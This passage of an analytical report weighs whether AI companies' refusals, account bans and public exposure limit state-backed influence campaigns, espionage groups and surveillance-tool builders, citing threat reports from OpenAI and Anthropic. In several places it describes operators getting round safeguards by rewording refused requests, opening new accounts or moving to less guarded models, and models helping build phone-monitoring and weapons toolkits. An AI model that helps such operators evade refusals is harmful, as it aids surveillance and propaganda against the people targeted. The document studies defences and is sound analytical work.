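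Users outside the United States depend on the American government's decisions. When it restricted Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026, Mythos 5 became unavailable, and Anthropic first restored it to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A European power company that wanted Specialized Access would have to accept an American government role in the review. Anthropic says that most operators of critical infrastructure need only Defense Access, and that it intends to keep expanding access in the US and overseas.

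Small organisations can have trouble qualifying for access. A self-employed penetration tester can't get Red Team Access as an individual, and a new firm without a recognised accreditation may have to wait until it is a year old. OpenAI offers individuals only Daybreak Blue, which doesn't change what GPT-6.2 Astra refuses. Anthropic offers individuals more, since those with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work.

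Both companies reply that ordinary security work needs no special access. Users can still review code and fix known flaws with the general models, and Anthropic lets applicants who qualify for a lower tier use it while their review continues. Anthropic has also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security work. Its scanning service, Claude Security, can run on Mythos 5, but Anthropic announced that option for customers on Enterprise plans, which a two-person firm is unlikely to have.

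The loss in performance outside security is slight. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to the safeguards.

Neither company offers a way to verify anonymously, which is the real obstacle for some people. A researcher who studies a government's spyware may have relatives within that government's reach, and might reasonably refuse to send a passport and a selfie to a company that also keeps users' conversations. The companies' only direct answer to this concern is to point unverified users to the general models.

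A human rights group that passed the business check could partly shield such a researcher by adding them to its own account, apparently without Anthropic separately checking the researcher's identity. This helps only people who have a group willing to vouch for them, and the group would then have to protect their names from the government it is investigating.

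## Whether a defence that a state can get round still helps

State operators have reworded refused requests, replaced banned accounts within days and run open-weight models that no company can switch off. A sceptic could argue from this record as follows:

1. A well-resourced state can get comparable help elsewhere.
2. Getting round a ban or a refusal costs it little.
3. A defence that an adversary can get round cheaply does not reduce harm.
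4. Therefore neither defence matters against states.

The conclusion follows only if all three premises hold for the same operator doing the same work, which is hard to meet because operators and their work vary so much. "A state" may be a foreign intelligence service with its own programmers, a provincial police office or a contractor's social media team, and the work may be anything from writing a thirty-word comment to spending months inside a ministry's email system.

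### Who can get comparable help elsewhere

Nearly every propaganda operator can get round a ban or a refusal. Open models are almost as useful as closed ones for writing short comments, and many operators already use several suppliers, so they lose little when one company closes their accounts. One example is an operation that OpenAI calls "No Bell", probably run from Russia, which placed articles in African media that praised Russia and attacked Western countries. Its user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that the Russian influence agency Politology paid for both ChatGPT and Claude.

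The premise is weaker for hacking, where that gap matters more. An elite service can make up some of the difference with its own specialists, so losing the best model probably slows it down more than it limits what it can do.

Smaller groups have more to lose from a ban. Anthropic found that the Chinese-speaking hacking group with two undergraduate members used Claude around the clock to search for unknown flaws in security products. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment in a single month, a pace that a few students could hardly have kept up by hand. If banned, the group could still replace part of what it lost, since publicly available frameworks now reproduce much of the software that attackers build around a model, according to Anthropic. Zhipu turned to less guarded models when Fable blocked it, which suggests that a substitute can be worth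 using even if it isn't as good.

The premise is therefore strongest for propaganda, where a better model makes the least difference, and weakest for small groups attempting difficult intrusions.

### What it costs to get round a defence

A banned operator can open a new account cheaply but can lose work stored in the old one. Anthropic describes influence operators who reused files of written doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions and kept shared lists of approved sources. Operators who store such files on their own computers can load them into another account in minutes, but those who rely on the service's memory have to rebuild them.

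Whether the extra cost of getting round a defence matters depends on what the operation is worth to the state. Anthropic argues that AI has made attacks cheaper while leaving the potential payoffs much the same, so targets that once weren't worth attacking now are. By the same reasoning, a defence that makes attacks more expensive should mean that some targets are no longer worth attacking.

Suppose an attacker has 100 possible targets, worth $100, $200 and so on up to $10,000. If an attack costs $6,000 in skilled labour, 40 targets are worth attacking. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the number rises to 90. If refusals and bans then add $500 to each attack, it falls to 85. These figures are invented, but they show that a defence can raise an attacker's costs by half and still protect only the five least valuable of the 50 targets that AI had made worth attacking.

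A $500 cost will not deter a spy service that wants a defence ministry's email, but it may deter a contractor working for a fixed fee. A police academy student with one account and no budget may give up.

Strictly, then, the third premise is false, because even a small burden on an adversary can prevent some harm. But the sceptic can still make the weaker claim that a defence reduces harm very little if an adversary can easily get round it. To answer that, we would have to show that the defence has an effect that does not depend on how hard it is to get round.

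### Four ways a defence can help

A refusal or a ban can affect an operation in at least four ways, and each needs different evidence.

| Effect | Meaning | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | The operator never gets the help, from any source | Leaked or seized records showing that the operator abandoned the work |
| Delay | The operator gets the help later | Dated milestones before and after, compared with the operator's usual pace |
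| Added cost | The operator spends more money, time or skill on the same result | Budgets and staffing records, or lower output from the same team |
| Exposure | Other people learn about the operation | Platforms, editors, officials or victims acting on what they have learned |

Outsiders can rarely see denial, delay or added cost, because these happen inside the operation. Exposure is much easier to document because it has public consequences. A shortage of evidence for the first three is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

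The plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi shows how little a single case can establish. ChatGPT refused to help, but the campaign went ahead within about two weeks, so the refusal did not prevent it. Nobody outside the unit knows when the campaign was meant to start, so the refusal may have caused a short delay or none. The campaign reached almost nobody, but the unit's other campaigns usually failed too, so the refusal may not be the reason.

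Refusal and account-level enforcement can also achieve different things. A refusal can deny a state the model's help, delay its work, or make that work harder or more expensive. Exposing the operation requires someone to investigate the account and tell others about it.

### Bans that came after the tool was built

Anthropic banned the consultant in Mali, but the phone-monitoring platform that its model had helped build kept running. A weapons group in Yemen, described in the company's September 2026 report, had also built a toolkit with the model's help before Anthropic banned the group. The toolkit worked offline, so Anthropic could not switch it off.

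A ban does more against an operation that needs a model every day than against one that needs it only until a tool works. The Russian-speaking operator in Bangui needed new scripts for each day's broadcasts, so losing Claude meant finding another writer at once. But if a tool takes six weeks to build and investigators take ten weeks to find the account, the ban comes four weeks after the tool is finished.

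For such tools, an early refusal is more useful than even a thorough ban later. Unfortunately, surveillance software is also among the things models have most readily helped with.

A late ban may still cause delays and add costs. Software needs repairs, and it may need updates when phone networks change their equipment. A single consultant built the system in Mali, and without Claude that consultant may take longer to fix faults or add features, although a local model could do some of the work. Maintenance records or a visible outage would help to show whether the ban had these effects.

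Exposure can still help after a tool is finished. A journalist in Bamako who learns that the platform covers all three national networks can stop arranging meetings with sources by phone, but has no unmonitored network to switch to. In the Yemeni case, governments that track weapons programmes are best placed to use the information.

### "Dark Clark" and the value of exposure

"Dark Clark" is OpenAI's name for the Russian campaign in Latin America that ran the Social Research Center, a fake research organisation, through an invented person called Mia Clark. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it is the first operation that OpenAI has rated Category Five on the Breakout Scale.

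The rating reflects an episode that began in Peru. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools from a fake address of the education directorate in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says that a Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish article about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

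The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material, though the exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk reported that at least some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. But the campaign also depended on a forged identity, credulous news outlets and salaried local researchers, who did much of the work on the centre's more than 60 articles.

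If OpenAI had banned these operators on their first day, they would have had to write their own reports and find another way to produce some of the forgeries. That would have meant a little more work for them, but it probably would not have stopped the emails to the schools.

By contrast, the operators exposed themselves considerably by describing their work in detail to an American company. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the "underlings" were using AI as a shortcut, as many people do, and that "it helped get them caught".

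However, OpenAI found that the operators sometimes took credit in their reports for events they had nothing to do with. Lautman gives the example of a fabricated story they claimed, about Argentina's president, Javier Milei, buying Cartier collars for his dogs. Earlier investigations had linked that story to Politology. OpenAI could not determine whether the operators worked for Politology or had stolen the credit.

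Other people can act on such disclosures. The same OpenAI report exposed an Iranian campaign that had placed almost 100 articles under seven invented bylines. Middle East Monitor, a British site that had published at least 21 of them, later took down the invented authors' pages. But on Daily Kos, an American site where anyone can post in the community section, one invented author's posts were still up when NPR published its story.

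After OpenAI exposed a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* noted that the institute's list of affiliates included at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

Sometimes only an AI company can link the parts of an influence operation. In 2025, OpenAI linked a set of posts on X to long anti-American articles on Latin American news sites, both from a Chinese operation. Ben Nimmo, the company's principal investigator, said in Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) that OpenAI could not have connected them without seeing how the operators used AI. Neither X nor the news sites could see both the posts and the articles.

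Exposing an operation can help its targets even if the operator opens a new account the next morning, because editors, researchers and platforms still know what they have learned. This is a reply even to the sceptic's more modest claim, but it supports investigation and gives little support for refusal.

Exposure also has limits, because it can come late and operators can learn from it. The Iranian campaign's articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so readers had more than a year to see the earliest ones before OpenAI's disclosure. A Russian office that has read about "Dark Clark" can write its next status report by hand or with a local model, and investigators would then lose their best source.

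### What AI-written text adds to an influence operation

The strongest evidence that AI-written text does little by itself comes from "Fish Food", OpenAI's name for a content farm linked to Rybar, the pro-Russian network. The main user once generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. One had over 150,000 views and another had 57.

The most-viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed from one with 827. OpenAI concluded that the difference in views was more likely due to follower counts than to AI having written the text.

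That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison is rough. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers and got more than 2,600 times as many views, so followers don't explain the whole difference, at least if views rise in proportion to them. The tweets were also worded differently, and OpenAI gives follower counts only for the two extremes.

Audiences can vary widely even when the account stays the same. Another Russian operation, "Stop News", which resumed after OpenAI first exposed it, had a TikTok channel with about 1,900 followers and an AI-generated newsreader. OpenAI found that the channel's most popular video had 63,300 views and its least popular had 87. The follower count can't explain much of that gap, which may be due to the subject, the timing or TikTok's recommendations.

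Neither case includes a measure of what the model added. Measuring that would require comparing AI-written posts with human-written ones from the same accounts over the same period. The data may exist, because the accounts that posted the Rybar user's comments sometimes also posted material that did not come from OpenAI's models. Until someone makes the comparison, the "Fish Food" case shows that AI text does not guarantee an audience, but not that the text is useless. One prompt still produced seven usable posts in a foreign language, which saved the operator some work. A ban would take away that saving, but Rybar's main Telegram channel would keep its 1.4 million subscribers.

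Text seems to matter more when an editor has to accept it. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, which OpenAI rated Category Four, and to write batches of comments, which it rated Category Two. The same people used the same company's models for both, so the difference probably comes from where the text appeared. Linvill told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write articles that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years earlier.

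"No Bell" followed a similar pattern. One of its Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none. Its articles did better, appearing on African news sites under the name Manuel Godsin, who supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that Godsin exists. Across the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed, OpenAI finds that those placing material in real media tend to reach further than those relying on fake accounts.

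Denying propagandists help with articles would therefore be more useful than denying them help with comments. It would also be harder to do fairly, because many honest writers ask a model to improve opinion pieces they have written in a second language.

### The threat reports as evidence

Most of these cases come from the companies' own reports, which are selective. Thirty influence operations were disclosed in two and a half years, or about one a month, but nobody knows how many operations used ChatGPT in that time.

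The operators who appear in the reports may also be the least careful. In The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*, Linvill doubted that China would use OpenAI's chatbot if it were serious about influencing the debate. If Linvill is right, the published cases overrepresent operators for whom the work mattered little.

Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. None of the first five influence operations that OpenAI disclosed, in May 2024, scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. By October 2026, OpenAI had reported one in Category Five. Operators may have become more effective, or OpenAI may have become better at finding the effective ones. In GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, Georgetown University researcher Josh Goldstein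 warned against reading too much into the 2024 results, and the same caution applies to the alarming results of 2026.

The companies also have interests in what they publish. A report full of bans makes a company look vigilant, and a report on a sophisticated attack also advertises what its model can do. OpenAI had a more direct interest in reporting the campaign against American data centres, because it needs data centres and some of the accounts were spreading false claims about ChatGPT. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership", which is also an argument for building more of it.

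But OpenAI did not exaggerate the campaign's results. It found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own accounts, as PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* reported. A company's individual findings therefore deserve more trust than its choice of cases or its account of their importance, particularly when those findings don't flatter the company.

Outside researchers complained that they could not check Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group. Critics including the security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the report gave no indicators that defenders could look for in their own networks. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, quoted by Ars Technica, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does.

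Anthropic's September 2026 report partly addresses the first complaint by including indicators for several groups, among them the Russian-speaking group that stole drone technology. The second complaint is harder to settle, because Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the work comes from records that only the company holds, and nobody could recalculate it from indicators.

The same 2025 report describes Anthropic's safeguards as "generally effective". To support that claim, Anthropic would need to know how many attempts the safeguards stopped and how many they missed. A report on one campaign that got through can't provide either number.

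Companies often don't know what happened outside their own service. OpenAI, for example, could not establish whether the users who posed as a Hong Kong consultancy had sent any of the emails they drafted to American officials and policy analysts.

This makes claims of prevention difficult to assess. Anthropic says it disrupted LKM's network of fake news sites before the network could build an authentic audience. But LKM had registered the sites in mid-2025, the earliest disruptions in Anthropic's report date from December, and the network had published at least 8,913 articles before the ban. It is unclear whether the network would have found readers without the ban.

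A comparison group would help to separate these possibilities. Suppose a company bans ten influence operations and none of them finds an audience afterwards. If eight in ten similar operations fail without being banned, the bans probably prevented about two successes, though the company could easily take credit for stopping all ten.

Companies could make a rough comparison without deliberately leaving any operation alone. They could count the posts from an operation's known fake accounts for a month before and a month after a ban, then do the same for accounts in the same network that never used the company's model. OpenAI seems to have found such a group in its tariffs case, where a related set of fake accounts posted nothing from ChatGPT. A sharp fall only among the accounts that had used the model would be evidence that the ban delayed the operation or made it harder to run. If both groups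 carried on as before, that would be strong evidence for the sceptic, and a list of bans would not rebut it.

### Protecting the targets

If operators can always find another model, it may be better to spend money on making their targets harder to harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take this view of AI risks in general. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call societal resilience the most neglected defence. Resilience here means the ability of people and institutions to withstand an attack, whatever tools the attacker uses.

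The cyber cases give this argument some support. Anthropic reports that the attacks it saw used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices, and that AI had changed their economics. A ministry that patches its servers and protects its passwords is safer from attackers whether they use Claude, an open-weight model or no AI at all, while a company's ban protects it only from attackers who use that company's model.

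Simple checks could also have stopped much of the propaganda. A school in Lima could have phoned the education directorate before holding its event. An editor could have looked up Manuel Godsin in Norway's national research database, where OpenAI found no record of him. Social media companies can remove the accounts an operation needs to reach anyone, whoever wrote its posts. The operators reported that platforms did this early in the Takaichi campaign. Meta also gave OpenAI the lead on "No Bell" and banned that operation's Facebook pages.

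But resilience also takes work and leaves gaps. Every school and newspaper has to make its own checks, while an AI company can ban one account that threatens many of them. Some attacks also reach people through systems they don't control. The Russian-speaking espionage group reached Ukrainian officials through hotel Wi-Fi, which the officials could avoid but not repair. The group also kept rebuilding its tools, so defences that rely on recognising known malware gave less protection against them.

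The most serious gap is for people whose own government is the attacker. Phone users in Mali can't secure the national networks against the state intelligence service, and Iranians profiled by a domestic security unit can't count on the police to protect them. In these cases, a foreign company that refuses to help build the software, or exposes it afterwards, may be one of the few institutions able to intervene.

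An AI company hosting a model may also see an operation before it starts, which targets and platforms cannot. In the Takaichi case, an investigator who had read the user's plan as soon as ChatGPT refused it would have had about two weeks to warn X, Pixiv and Takaichi's office.

This advantage depends on the operators planning on a hosted model, and on someone noticing in time. But the operators of "Dark Clark" mostly reported on work they had already done. OpenAI could explain publicly how the schools in Lima had been fooled, but the reports probably came too late for anyone to warn the schools.

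Seeing a plan early also helps little unless someone acts on it. An AI company can't delete a post on X, check a newspaper's bylines or repair a ministry's servers, and the people who can do so don't see the prompts. More spending on resilience would therefore make the companies' investigations more valuable, provided the companies pass on what they find quickly and in a form the targets can use. For propaganda, where another model is always available, resilience seems a better use of additional money than training models to refuse more political writing. The case for training models to refuse more is stronger for hacking, because denying an attacker the best model for even a few months gives defenders time to make repairs.
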